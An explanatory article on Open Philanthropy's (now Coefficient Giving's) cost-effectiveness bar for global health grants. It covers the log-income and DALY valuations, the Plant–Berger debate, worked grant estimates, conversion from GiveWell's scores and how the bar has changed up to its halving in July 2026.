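# Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness bar for global health and wellbeing grants

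## What the bar measures: income, health and the 1x unit

Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness bar is the lowest expected return at which it will normally make a grant in global health and wellbeing. The San Francisco grantmaker, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, measures returns in multiples of the good that $1 does for a person with an income of $50,000 a year. A grant that does a thousand times as much good per dollar has a cost-effectiveness of 1,000x. The bar has stood at about 1,000x since July 2026, when the funder halved it. For a health programme, that means a year of healthy life for every $100 spent, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

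Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Much of it goes where GiveWell advises. GiveWell researches health and poverty programmes in poor countries and recommends those that do the most good per dollar. It raised $616 million and directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year (GiveWell, 2026). Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in 2017, but the ties remain close. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Coefficient Giving's Otis Reid (2026) put the commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households, matters here mainly as a point of comparison. GiveWell also has a bar, which was 6x as of May 2026 (GiveWell,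 2026), but it is a multiple of GiveWell's own benchmark, so the two organisations' figures are not directly comparable.

A funder that pays for both vaccines and better-paid work needs a way to compare their benefits. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives the example of choosing between raising 100,000 people's incomes by 10% for a year and preventing 1,000 cases of tuberculosis. Coefficient Giving converts both into a unit of benefit written $CG (earlier, "OP dollars"). One $CG is the good done by giving $1 to someone with an annual income of $50,000, which was close to US GDP per head when the funder adopted the figure. Dividing a grant's expected benefit in $CG by its cost in ordinary dollars gives the grant's multiple.

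### Income

Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that welfare rises with the natural logarithm of income, ln y. A given percentage rise in income therefore does the same good for everyone. The slope of ln y is 1/y, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income. A dollar for someone on $500 a year does 100 times as much good as a dollar for someone on $50,000, and counts as $CG 100.

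For gains of any size the funder uses a formula:

value in $CG = $50,000 × people × ln(1 + % rise) × years

Open Philanthropy compares income with health using a "unit of log income", a rise of 1 in the natural logarithm of one person's income for a year, which is worth $CG 50,000. Doubling one person's income for a year raises the logarithm by ln 2, or about 0.693, so it is worth about $CG 35,000. This value does not depend on the starting income, but the cost of the doubling does. Doubling an income of $500 costs $500, a return of about 69x, while doubling an income of $50,000 costs $50,000, a return of about 0.7x. The return at $500 is below 100x because each additional dollar goes to someone who is already slightly better off. The same total percentage gain is therefore worth more when it is spread across many people, and a 1% rise for each of 100 people is worth almost $CG 50,000.

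Open Philanthropy adds one person's gain to another's loss, which economists often decline to do, and applies a single curve relating income to wellbeing to everyone in the world. Its evidence for the shape of the curve comes partly from surveys. Presenting the method at the Center for Global Development seminar *Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritization Framework* (2022), Open Philanthropy research fellow Peter Favaloro cited findings that a 10% rise in income is associated with the same improvement in reported wellbeing at any level of income.

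The logarithm also shows how demanding 1,000x is. GiveDirectly's recipients are roughly 100 times poorer than the $50,000 benchmark, so Open Philanthropy scores cash transfers at very roughly 100x after overheads. A plain transfer could reach 1,000x only if the recipient lived on about $50 a year. An income programme for people on $500 a year has to add around ten dollars to their incomes for every dollar it costs to reach 1,000x. Some health programmes in poor countries can instead reach it by saving lives very cheaply.

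### A year of healthy life

Open Philanthropy measures health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is roughly a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Dying ten years early counts as 10 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition 20% as bad as death counts as 2. The severity weights come from the Global Burden of Disease project, which surveys the general public and sets chickenpox at 0.006 and severe malaria at 0.113. Open Philanthropy does not necessarily endorse these weights, but it uses DALYs because the project publishes them for the whole world. Errors in the weights have a limited effect on its estimates, since deaths account for about 97% of the DALYs lost by children under five in sub-Saharan Africa.

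Since November 2021 the funder has valued averting one DALY at $CG 100,000, or 2 units of log income. The $100 in the current bar follows from this value, because $CG 100,000 of benefit for $100 is 1,000x. For a person on $500 a year, 2 units of log income correspond to two years' income, or $1,000, and each of those dollars counts as $CG 100. The $CG 100,000 is therefore not a price that a poor family would pay.

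### Why the value of a DALY doubled in 2021

Before that date, Open Philanthropy valued a DALY at $50,000. Favaloro and Alexander Berger, then the organisation's co-chief executive, wrote the November 2021 update that changed this, and Berger could explain the old figure only from memory. He recalled similar numbers in older health economics and a British threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of healthy life. The figure also fitted GiveWell's view that its life-saving charities did about ten times as much good as cash transfers. He had also thought it wrong to value a year of life far above GDP per head, because the total value at stake would then exceed the size of the whole economy. By 2021 he considered this last argument a mistake.

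The case for a higher figure rested largely on what people give up to reduce their risk of dying. Researchers either ask them (would you rather cut this year's risk of death by 1%, or earn $500 more?) or look at how much extra pay they accept for dangerous jobs. Deena Mousa, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told Yeoh (2026), in *Deena Mousa*, that a family that chooses a cheaper house near a source of toxins implicitly puts a price on a year of life.

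In rich countries, such studies value a year of life at 2.5 to 4 years of income, which on the logarithmic model means 2.5 to 4 units of log income. Results in poorer countries vary widely. Mahmud's 2009 study in rural Bangladesh implies about 0.6, and a 2013 study by Qin and colleagues in China implies about 7. Extrapolating from rich countries also gives a wide range, from 0.5 to 4 under mainstream assumptions, because the result depends on how fast the value of life rises with income. If the two rise in proportion, the top American figure of 4 years of income also applies to the poorest countries. If the value of life rises by 11% for every 10% rise in income, the prediction for someone with a hundredth of US income drops to about 2.5.

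In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight, commissioned by GiveWell, surveyed families in rural Kenya and Ghana who lived on roughly $300 per person per year. Their answers implied that they valued a year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. Of all the people studied in the evidence the update uses, these respondents are the most similar to those the grants reach. But the survey has a serious weakness, because only about 34% of respondents could tell that a 1 in 100 risk of death is larger than a 2 in 1,000 risk.

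Surveys of life satisfaction suggested a higher value for an extra year of life. Favaloro and Berger estimated from a chart by the economists Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) that a person near the global poverty line would need about 64 times the income to report twice the satisfaction. If a year at double satisfaction is worth as much as two years at the old level, an extra year of life is worth ln 64, or about 4, units of log income. They treated this as only suggestive because nobody knows whether a doubled survey score means doubled wellbeing.

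GiveWell's own weights were lower, at 1.6 units for each year of life saved by preventing an adult's death from malaria. GiveWell measures value in doublings of one person's yearly consumption and gives a year lost to disability a weight of 2.3. Multiplying that weight by 0.693, the natural log of 2, converts it to the same 1.6 units.

Favaloro and Berger settled on 2, just under the bottom of IDinsight's range and well under the life-satisfaction figure. One reason was that richer people seem to give up a larger share of their income for safety, so a high value in poor countries would imply an even higher one in rich countries, above what studies there find. They left the value for rich countries open and proposed to test values from 2 to 6. They also did not want to stray far from GiveWell, partly because they respected its judgement and partly because most of their life-saving grants went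 through it. They feared having to reverse a large change later, and noted that they already favoured health more than other philanthropists did. They considered any choice fairly arbitrary and wanted a round number to make that clear.

Coefficient Giving now describes the figure as the middle of a range from six months to ten years of income, or $25,000 to $500,000 at its reference income. That description holds only on a logarithmic scale, where the midpoint is about $112,000. The arithmetic midpoint is $262,500.

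The 2021 update also reduced the number of DALYs assigned to a child's death, which offset part of the increase. Open Philanthropy had been inconsistent about this number and now adopted 51, based on GiveWell's weights. GiveWell gives a child's death from malaria 60% more weight than an adult's, which Open Philanthropy interprets as 32 DALYs. Life tables for Kenya would give 68, the average number of years a child under five there can still expect to live. The Global Burden of Disease project's figure is 84 or more, because it applies a life expectancy at birth of 88 years to everyone, wherever they live.

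| Basis for the count | DALYs per death under five | Value at $50,000 per DALY | Value at $100,000 per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights | 51 | $CG 2.55 million | $CG 5.1 million |
| Kenyan life tables | 68 | $CG 3.4 million | $CG 6.8 million |
| Global Burden of Disease | 84 | $CG 4.2 million | $CG 8.4 million |

Counting a child's death as 51 years at the new value, instead of 68 at the old one, makes preventing it worth 50% more. A charity that prevents one for $5,000 moves from 680x to 1,020x. The rise is only about a fifth where Open Philanthropy had previously used the Global Burden of Disease count, as it did in much of its own analysis. Scores rise less for programmes that raise incomes as well as preventing child deaths, and don't change for programmes that only raise incomes. GiveWell estimated that a vitamin A programme in Kenya prevented 14 child deaths and added 500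 units of log income per $100,000. Its score went from 747x to 977x.

### Plant's objection and Berger's reply

Health and income are, on most views, good because of what they do for people's lives. In *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2022) objected that the funder had never said what that ultimate good is. Hedonists say wellbeing is happiness, desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, and others say it is made up of several goods, such as knowledge, love and achievement. Plant thought Open Philanthropy drew on opposing accounts without choosing between them. Evidence from risky jobs and hypothetical trade-offs shows what people want. Because many of IDinsight's respondents misjudged a simple risk, Plant thought this evidence deserves weight only if ill-informed wants count. Life-satisfaction surveys belong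 to a different approach, and Plant argued that if reported wellbeing is good enough to determine the income curve, the funder could use it to measure everything. His own organisation, the Happier Lives Institute, had used it to assess psychotherapy, and estimated that treating depression in poor countries does about nine times as much good per dollar as giving cash.

He also questioned the step from a 64-fold income to 4 units. Moving from 4 to 8 on a ten-point scale doubles a person's wellbeing only if 0 is the neutral point, where life is neither good nor bad. If the neutral point is 5, the same move is from −1 to +3, and prolonging a life at 4 is a harm. If satisfaction rises by 4 points for each 64-fold rise in income, one unit of log income raises it by slightly under one point. A year of life at 4 is then worth about 4 units if the neutral point is 0, about 2 units if it is 2, and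 nothing if it is 4. IDinsight's respondents in Kenya averaged 2.3.

How bad a death is also depends on philosophical assumptions. On the deprivationist view, death is bad because of the good years it takes away, so a small child loses most. On the time-relative interest account, a small child loses less than the count of years suggests, because its psychological connection to its future self is still weak. Plant and his colleagues roughly estimated that preventing the death of a child under five is worth 154 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year on deprivationism, and 33 times as much on the time-relative interest account. Open Philanthropy's 2021 weights imply about 147 times. But it took the count of years from GiveWell, which had given 60% of the weight to a survey of its donors without explaining why their opinions should count for so much. The resulting values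 for different ages don't follow any single theory. GiveWell assigns 84 units to a newborn's death, 134 to that of a child between five and nine, and 12 to that of someone over 80.

Population ethics, which concerns the value of creating new people, raises a similar difficulty. The economist David Roodman had estimated for GiveWell that for every two lives saved, parents have about one fewer child. If so, someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing should count saving lives at about half its apparent value, while someone who thinks that only people who will exist anyway matter can ignore the missing births. Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that it had no settled view. Plant replied that leaving fertility out of the calculation amounts to taking the second position.

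He proposed that the funder state its position and extend its practice of worldview diversification, which divides money among several moral and empirical outlooks instead of ranking every grant on one scale. He suggested perhaps four outlooks within global health alone, one for each combination of two ways of measuring wellbeing and two accounts of why death is bad.

Berger replied in a comment on the online version of the review. He wrote that Open Philanthropy uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable factual, methodological and moral beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Each additional worldview makes it harder to put money where it does most good, so he wanted a strong practical reason before adding any. He was also less troubled by inconsistency than a philosopher would be. He asked of a critique how the funder would spend differently if the critique were right, and how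 much less good it was doing because of the error. He cited, as an example, an analysis attached to the 2021 update, which found that picking the wrong moral weight typically sacrificed only 2–5% of the good the funder could do.

Berger thought Plant's arguments supported what Open Philanthropy was already doing. He called a neutral point of 5 "somewhere between unreasonable and unconscionable", and argued that with a low one the satisfaction data would support spending more on saving lives. He thought that hedonism, taken seriously, would favour farm animals over human mental health. On fertility, he argued that Roodman had counted only one generation. If two averted deaths lead to one fewer birth, one additional child still grows up and can have children. At the birth rates in those countries, Berger expected the descendants to make up the shortfall within a few decades.

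Plant responded that he was defending survey measures, not hedonism, and that the 2–5% could hold only for a restricted set of moral views. The update supports the second point. It tested the effect of a threefold error in one number, valuing a year of life in rich countries at 2 units when the true value was 6, or the reverse. Switching between the two accounts of death changes the value of saving a child almost fivefold, and moving the neutral point can turn a benefit into a harm. Berger's argument about direction has force for anyone who shares his low neutral point, but he did not say exactly where he would put that point or defend the choice, and he did not plan to continue the exchange.

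The two men disagreed less about population ethics than it seemed, since both accepted that long-run effects could substantially change the value of saving a life. Their practical disagreement was about mental health. Applying Plant's ratio directly to Open Philanthropy's scale, where cash scores about 100x, puts psychotherapy near 900x, close to the 1,000x bar that applied when he wrote and applies again now.

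## How a grant is scored, and how far the score can be trusted

Before making a large grant, Coefficient Giving's staff estimate how much good it will do per dollar. They call the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation, though many involve dozens of assumptions. They first list what has to happen for the grant to help anyone and give each step a probability. Next they estimate how many people would benefit each year if it all worked, how much health or income each would gain, and for how long. They convert these gains to $CG, allow for the chance of failure and divide by the cost:

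multiple = $CG of benefit per year × years of benefit × chance of success ÷ cost in dollars

Hickman (2025) explains in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* how staff decide how many years of benefit to count. Some benefits end by themselves, as when a new government reverses a policy, so staff estimate how long they will last. A new vaccine stays useful indefinitely, but someone else would probably have developed it eventually, so staff count only the years by which the grant brings the benefit forward. They assume five years by default, fewer in a busy field and more in a neglected one. To estimate the chance of success, they often start from historical rates, such as the 50% chance that a phase 1 trial leads to a phase 2 trial, and adjust for the project. If other funders share the cost, Coefficient Giving claims only part of the benefit.

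### A scanner for lead in paint

One of the funder's published examples is a $350,000 grant to test a handheld scanner that detects lead in paint. The grantee would measure 200 to 300 painted samples with both the scanner and laboratory equipment, develop a standard method and train one national government's staff to use it. The grant does little good unless other governments then adopt the method and use it to get lead out of the paint market. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) gives these estimates:

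| Estimate | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Paint's share of the lead burden in low- and middle-income countries | 5% | 5–20% |
| Chance that the scanner becomes an accepted reference method | 50% | 40–75% |
| Share of the burden in countries that adopt it | 20% | 10–40% |
| Fall in leaded paint from formal producers (60% of the market) | 20% | 10–30% |
| Fall in leaded paint from informal producers (40% of the market) | 50% | 25–90% |
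| Share of the credit that goes to developing the method | 10% | 5–20% |
| Years by which the grant speeds up development | 8 | none given |
| Funder's share of the credit for development | 80% | none given |

Paint causes 5% of the lead burden, and 20% of that is in adopting countries, so the scanner could affect 1% of the total. Leaded paint in those countries would fall by 32% (12 points from formal producers and 20 from informal ones). A 50% chance of acceptance halves the effect, so the expected cut in the total lead burden is 0.16%.

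Coefficient Giving values that burden at about $CG 2.3 trillion a year by multiplying 117 million babies by 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and counting each microgram as $CG 3,900. Cutting the burden by 0.16% is worth about $CG 3.6 billion a year. It gives most of the credit to the people who use the scanner and enforce the rules. After the two credit adjustments, eight years of benefit come to about $CG 2.3 billion, or about 23,000 years of healthy life. Dividing by $350,000 gives about 6,500x.

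The bar was then about 2,000x, and the grant stays above it if only one estimate is at the pessimistic end of its range. If every estimate with a range is at its pessimistic end, the score drops to about 600x, and if all are at their optimistic ends, it exceeds 250,000x. Neither extreme is likely. The eight-year speed-up has no range, and replacing it with the default of five years would reduce the score to about 4,100x.

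Staff also revise these numbers as they learn more. Coefficient Giving funded a $320,000 trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an additional treatment for tuberculosis. It estimated that the drug, if it worked, would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year, and that the grant would bring this forward by one year. With a 40% chance of success and $7 million in total research and rollout costs, the score was about 3,000x. More than a year later, staff thought a 30% chance of success and a three-year speed-up were better guesses, and they expected widespread use to take 18 years instead of 8. If tuberculosis cases fall by 2% a year, as the original calculation assumed, these changes together raise the score by roughly 80%.

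The scanner has a 50% chance of failing to become a reference method, and Coefficient Giving is willing to fund projects that are much more likely to fail. It gives the example of a project with a 10% chance of a 30,000x return. The expected return is 0.1 × 30,000x, or 3,000x, so the project passes a 2,000x bar just as a project with a near-certain 3,000x return would. About nine in ten such projects would achieve nothing.

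### Why the estimates are probably too high

In 2019 Berger compared Open Philanthropy's own grants with a bar of 1,000x. Since 2015 it had made roughly 300 grants, worth almost $200 million, in scientific research and in policy areas such as criminal justice and immigration. He found that staff had estimated the return in advance for 33 of the largest, which totalled $73 million. All 33 reached 100x, which had been the bar. Only eight, worth about $32 million, reached 1,000x, and more than half of that money went to Target Malaria, a project to develop genetically modified mosquitoes.

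Berger expected even these figures to be too high, for reasons he gave in Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*. Programme officers did the calculations themselves, generally for grants they already wanted to make, and he thought he and his colleagues were likely to be generous to their own proposals. Many calculations ignored things that would lower the result, such as the possibility that extra money may do less good as a grantee grows or that the research behind a policy may not replicate. Staff also took disputed numbers at face value, including the cost of a year in prison and the chance that a campaign would change policy.

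Hickman reports that, in an internal review of about 1,000 predictions, events to which staff gave a chance of about 40% happened about 35% of the time. This optimism is slight, but it compounds. A calculation that multiplies three such probabilities would overstate the chance of success by about half. The review also didn't test estimates of the size of the benefits, and much of the scanner's score depends on how much leaded paint would decline once governments adopted the method.

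Berger's main defence of the grants was that a few big successes can make up for many weaker grants. If one or two of the large science grants did ten times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities, the grants as a whole would beat those charities. Weighted by money, the average of the 33 estimates was modestly above 1,000x. However, a few high estimates can dominate such an average, and a very high estimate is more likely than a middling one to contain a mistake in the grant's favour. Berger acknowledged that his doubts about the estimates applied to the average too, and he thought better calculations would more likely than not make the grants look weaker compared with GiveWell's charities.

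He also had a rough way to judge whether a high score was plausible. In five published collections of estimates, mostly for health programmes, a programme one standard deviation above the average was 5 to 10 times as cost-effective as the average one. Errors in the estimates probably exaggerated that spread. He concluded that a health programme could believably be 10 times as good as cash, but that a claim of 100 times deserved more scepticism.

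### Comparing and converting GiveWell's scores

GiveWell provides an outside check on the funder's scores. Researchers from both organizations scored one set of grants in 2022 and a new set in 2025. They nearly agreed on GiveWell's grants, where the funder's estimates averaged 1.11 times GiveWell's in 2025. GiveWell discounts the evidence more heavily but also counts more secondary benefits, such as the income people gain from better health, and these differences largely cancel out. The gap was wider on the funder's own grants, where its estimates were 1.27 times GiveWell's in 2022 and about 3 times in 2025.

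The wider gap fits Berger's suspicion but doesn't confirm it. The two exercises used different researchers and different grants, so Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) could not isolate the cause. Many of the funder's grants pay for research or policy work, where someone has to guess how often projects succeed and how long the effects last. GiveWell is more sceptical about such guesses, which is partly why it funds less of this work. GiveWell also puts less weight on the comparison than the funder does.

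Coefficient Giving gave both teams' views equal weight and raised its adjustment for GiveWell's scores from 1.18 to 1.6. It did not show the arithmetic, but a simple average reproduces the result. If GiveWell scores one of its own grants at 1, the funder scores it at 1.11, and the average is about 1.06. If the funder scores one of its own grants at 1, GiveWell scores it at about 0.33, and the average is about 0.67. Dividing 1.06 by 0.67 gives 1.6. The same method with the 2022 gap of 1.27 gives 1.18.

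The conversion also depends on how much of the benefit comes through health, because Coefficient Giving puts 25% more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell does. It had assumed that health accounted for half the benefits of GiveWell's grants, but raised this to 77% after reviewing a sample in 2024, which increased the correction for health from about 1.13 to 1.19. With the new adjustment of 1.6, GiveWell's grants looked 44% better than before.

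These corrections apply to multiples of GiveWell's benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day (in 2017 dollars, adjusted for local prices). GiveWell counts only the rise in the recipients' own consumption, not effects on their health or the wider economy. Each dollar buys about 0.003 doublings of one person's yearly consumption. At $CG 35,000 per doubling, the benchmark is a little over 100x on the funder's scale.

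Multiplying by 1.19 for health and by 1.6 converts each 1x on GiveWell's scale to about 200x, and 9x to about 1,800x. Coefficient Giving put 9x at roughly 2,000x, and the rounding of 0.003 is enough to explain the difference. At Coefficient Giving's rate, 4.5x is about 1,000x, the figure it used when it lowered the bar in July 2026, and GiveWell's 6x bar is about 1,300x. The rate has changed a lot since 2021, when Open Philanthropy converted 7–8x to about 900–1,100x. The same scores would now convert to about 1,600–1,800x.

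### Is cash still worth 100x?

GiveDirectly's main programme sends about $1,000 to each household in poor villages in five African countries. Until November 2025 it was the basis of GiveWell's benchmark, so GiveWell scored it at 1x. GiveWell reviewed the evidence in 2024 and now puts the programme at 3 to 4 times the benchmark. It has kept the benchmark at about its old value so that its other scores remain comparable. Open Philanthropy's figure of 100x for cash transfers therefore still matches the benchmark but not GiveWell's current estimate for GiveDirectly's programme.

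The biggest reason for the change is the effect on people who receive nothing. A farmer who gets a transfer may pay a miller to grind more grain, and the miller may then buy more eggs. A trial by Egger and colleagues, which gave cash to 10,500 households in western Kenya, found that each dollar generated about $2.50 of local economic activity, with almost no inflation. Four other studies of GiveDirectly found no effect on non-recipients or a slightly negative one. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) uses a compromise estimate that neighbours gain 60% to 70% as much as recipients, which by itself nearly doubles the programme's score.

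GiveWell also concluded that recipients outside Kenya were poorer than it had assumed and that their gains lasted longer. Early results from Kenya suggested that transfers cut deaths among under-fives by 46%, so GiveWell added a benefit for children's survival, but halved the effect. Even the full effect would add less than 1x, because saving a life this way would still cost about $100,000 at $1,000 per household. The final estimates range from 2.6x in Kenya to 3.8x in Malawi.

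Most of these benefits are income, so the correction for health hardly applies. At the rate implied by the funder's pairing of 9x with 2,000x, GiveDirectly's 3–4x converts to about 350–470x, or about 560–750x after the 1.6 adjustment. Cash may therefore do more than half as much good per dollar as the current bar requires.

The estimate could still rise or fall. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) gives a range of 2.0x to 4.1x for Rwanda. Taking the spillovers in the Kenyan trial at face value would raise the programme to 4–6x, and the upper end of that range is above 1,000x on the funder's scale. Unpublished follow-up data showing that recipients' gains last five to seven years would have a similar effect. But GiveWell has not yet worked out whether its health programmes also have spillovers. If they do, cash would lose some of its gain relative to them.

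GiveWell thinks the gap is small enough that a better version of the programme might close it. In November 2025 it recommended $4.6 million for three pilots, which add business grants, target young adults or combine cash with new footbridges. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) estimates them at 4x to 6x. The bar for programmes that raise incomes is 6x, and for these programmes GiveWell gives saving a life half its usual weight relative to income.

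### Differences too small to act on

In 2021, Favaloro and Berger were not confident that the bar, or the estimates they compared with it, were "even within a factor of 2 of correct". They did not expect such calculations to distinguish 800x from 1,000x reliably. On that view, a score between 500x and 2,000x does not show whether a grant truly clears a 1,000x bar. GiveDirectly's programme, at 560–750x, is in that range.

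GiveWell's record suggests that they were not being too cautious. Its models are far more thorough than the funder's, yet they have been wrong by more than a factor of 2. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) re-examined a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents small sums to have their children vaccinated. It raised the grant's score from 11x to 25x, mainly because the cost per child had halved. It also lowered the score of a vitamin A programme in Nigeria from 24x to between 2x and 11x, depending on the state, because new data showed that fewer children lacked the vitamin and more were already getting supplements. But a later review of a bed-net grant in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found it about as cost-effective as GiveWell had first estimated. GiveWell's Alex Cohen called the estimates made before a grant "pretty noisy" in the webinar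 *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026).

In 2023 Berger and Oehlsen, both then at Open Philanthropy, expected its bar and GiveWell's to differ by up to 30% and considered that within the margin of error. Today's gap, between 4.5x and GiveWell's 6x, is about a third. Small changes in a bar can still change total funding a lot, because many grants may lie close to it. GiveWell estimates in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that lowering its bar from 8x to 6x may add about $90 million in grants this year.

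A score is more informative when it is far above the bar. The funder's and GiveWell's estimates for the funder's own grants differ by a factor of three on average. If the scanner's score were too high by that much, the corrected score would still be about 2,200x. The same correction would reduce the tuberculosis trial's score from 3,000x to 1,000x, which is half the bar at the time and equal to the bar now. When a score is that close to the bar, the grantee's track record may be a better guide than further calculation.

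## How the level is set, and why it has moved

The bar depends on how much money Open Philanthropy expects to have and how good it expects its future grants to be. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) describes an ideal way to set it. Open Philanthropy would list every grant it could make over the next 50 years, roughly the period in which its main donors want to give away their wealth, and rank the grants by expected good per dollar. It would then allocate money to the grants in order, starting with the best, until the money ran out. The bar would be the expected good per dollar of the last grant it could afford.

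The bar falls when Open Philanthropy has more money to spend, because it can then fund less cost-effective grants. It rises when better opportunities appear, because they use up money that would otherwise have gone to the weakest grants.

The ranking has to allow for investment returns. At 7% a year, $1 million invested in 2022 becomes about $2 million by 2032. A $2 million grant in 2032 therefore ranks equally with a $1 million grant in 2022 that does the same amount of good, even though the later grant does half as much good per dollar. Mainly for this reason, Open Philanthropy expected in 2021 its bar to fall by about 4% a year. At that rate, a bar of 1,000x would drop to about 660x after ten years.

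The funder wants the same bar for all its global health and wellbeing programmes because unequal bars waste money. Suppose one programme makes grants down to 1,000x while another has to turn down grants at 2,000x. Moving $1 million from the first to the second would add about $CG 1 billion of benefit, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The gap would shrink as more money moved, and moving money would stop helping once the last dollar in each programme did equal good.

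Small departures from the ideal split do little harm. The loss is roughly the misallocated amount times half the resulting gap in marginal returns. In 2022 Open Philanthropy estimated that giving GiveWell's charities $100 million too much or too little would do about as much harm as wasting $5 million, which implies a gap of about 10% of the bar. The gap grows with the size of the error, so misallocating twice as much money does about four times as much harm.

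### Spending 8–10% a year

Open Philanthropy can't list the grants it will make over 50 years, so it estimated the best pace of spending with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly varied inputs. The main reason to spend early is that cheap ways to save lives will become scarcer as child mortality and poverty decline and other donors arrive. The main reasons to wait are that investments grow and research may uncover better grants. For programmes like GiveWell's, the best strategy in the model was to spend roughly 8–10% a year of the remaining assets meant for them.

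Staff aim to set the bar so that the coming year's grants above it total 8–10% of the assets. If a fund of $10 billion falls to $6 billion, spending at 9% falls from $900 million to $540 million, and the bar has to rise until only $540 million of grants clear it.

If investments return 7%, spending 9% a year shrinks the fund by 2–3% a year, so the annual budget gradually declines. Favaloro and Berger thought this result might come from the model's simplifications. The model also assumed that returns to grantmaking decline in the same way however quickly spending grows. In practice, a funder that tried to quadruple its spending within a year would probably have to accept much weaker grants than one that took a decade.

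### The bar since 2015

| Date | Bar | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100x | Cash transfers could absorb very large sums |
| July 2019 | About 1,000x, tentatively | GiveWell had unfunded opportunities that were 5–15 times as good as cash |
| November 2021 | About 1,000x in new units | A higher value for health offset the effect of having more money |
| July 2022 | 1,100–1,200x | Assets had fallen by about 40%, and GiveWell had found more good grants than expected |
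| October 2023 | Just over 2,000x | Assets were still down by a third, planned spending was lower, and new programmes had found better grants |
| December 2025 | About 2,000x | Assets had grown by about 50%, but better opportunities offset most of the effect |
| July 2026 | About 1,000x | The funder expected much more money from Good Ventures and other donors |

Open Philanthropy raised the bar tenfold in July 2019, when it changed its mind about what its last dollar could buy. In 2015, GiveWell considered only three of its top charities better than cash transfers. It rated them 5 to 10 times as good as cash, and together they could use about $145 million more in the short term. Open Philanthropy had billions to give away and thought these opportunities might run out, leaving cash as the best remaining use of its money.

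Coefficient Giving says that by the end of 2018, seven such charities had room for $290 million in funding, and the best unfilled funding gaps were about 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. Cash transfers were valued at 100x, so a range of 5 to 15 times cash was 500–1,500x, which Berger rounded to 1,000x. Because $290 million was small compared with the funder's wealth, the new bar also relied on GiveWell's expectation that it would find more funding opportunities.

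### The 2021 calculation

In November 2021, Open Philanthropy kept its bar at 1,000x but changed nearly everything that went into it. A typical GiveWell grant then produced half its benefit by raising incomes and half by preventing deaths, so the new health weights raised its score by about 25%. This alone would have raised the bar from 1,000x to roughly 1,300x without changing which grants passed.

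Meanwhile, Favaloro and Berger estimated that expected funding for GiveWell's recommendations, from all donors, had doubled since 2019. They modelled the good done by an additional dollar as

marginal return = constant × funding^(−0.375)

Doubling the funding multiplies the marginal return by 2^(−0.375), or about 0.77, a fall of 23%. Applied to 1,300x, this gives almost exactly 1,000x.

Several smaller changes also affected the bar. GiveWell expected to find about $400 million of grants that year at 8 times cash or better, slightly more than the two authors would have predicted, which raised the bar a little. The spending model implied faster spending, which lowered it, as did the prospect of new donors, some of them made rich by the cryptocurrency boom. Altogether, the authors estimated that the bar had fallen by about 20%. For GiveWell's mix of grants, "1,000x" was therefore an easier standard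 to meet in 2021 than in 2019.

Research and advocacy could have justified a higher bar if they offered enough grants well above GiveWell's level. Favaloro and Berger expected to find many such grants, but doubted there would be enough to absorb billions of dollars a year. About 5 million children under five were dying each year, and preventing all those deaths at GiveWell's cost per life saved would have taken $20–35 billion a year, if that cost had held at that scale. Work that was ten times as cost-effective and could absorb more than $3 billion a year would have to do about as much good as ending child mortality. Favaloro and Berger didn't consider this decisive, but it shows how hard it would be to beat GiveWell by a wide margin while spending billions.

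### The doubling in 2023 and the halving in 2026

The stock market fell in 2022, and by July the funder's assets were down about 40% from the end of 2021. GiveWell was also on track to find at least $600 million of grants at 8 times cash or better, instead of the expected $430 million. Both changes raise the bar, but it rose only 10–20%. Total grants still grew that year, from roughly $400 million to over $650 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

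The bar then nearly doubled by October 2023. Berger and Oehlsen gave three reasons: assets were about a third below their 2021 peak; the funder planned to spend less on global health than it had expected, as it reconsidered how to divide money between that and catastrophic risks; and it had found many high-return grants through new programmes in areas such as South Asian air quality and foreign aid policy. The fall in assets probably explains little of the rise after July 2022, because assets had recovered slightly since then. Lower planned spending and stronger competition for the money look more important.

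Better opportunities also explain why the bar hardly moved in 2025. Good Ventures' assets had grown by about 50% since the end of 2023. If the 2021 formula for GiveWell's charities had applied to all the funder's global health work, the extra money would have lowered the bar by about 14%, from 2,100x to 1,800x. Coefficient Giving lowered the bar only to 2,000x because it had found good new grants in areas such as economic growth and lead exposure.

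Coefficient Giving lowered the bar in July 2026 largely because it expects Good Ventures and other donors to give much more in the coming years, which will use up the cheapest ways to save lives. It thinks donors as a group do most good when their combined spending is fairly even over time, so those with money available now should spend more before the others start giving. Grantees also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use much larger sums. Rapid progress in AI was a secondary reason to spend sooner.

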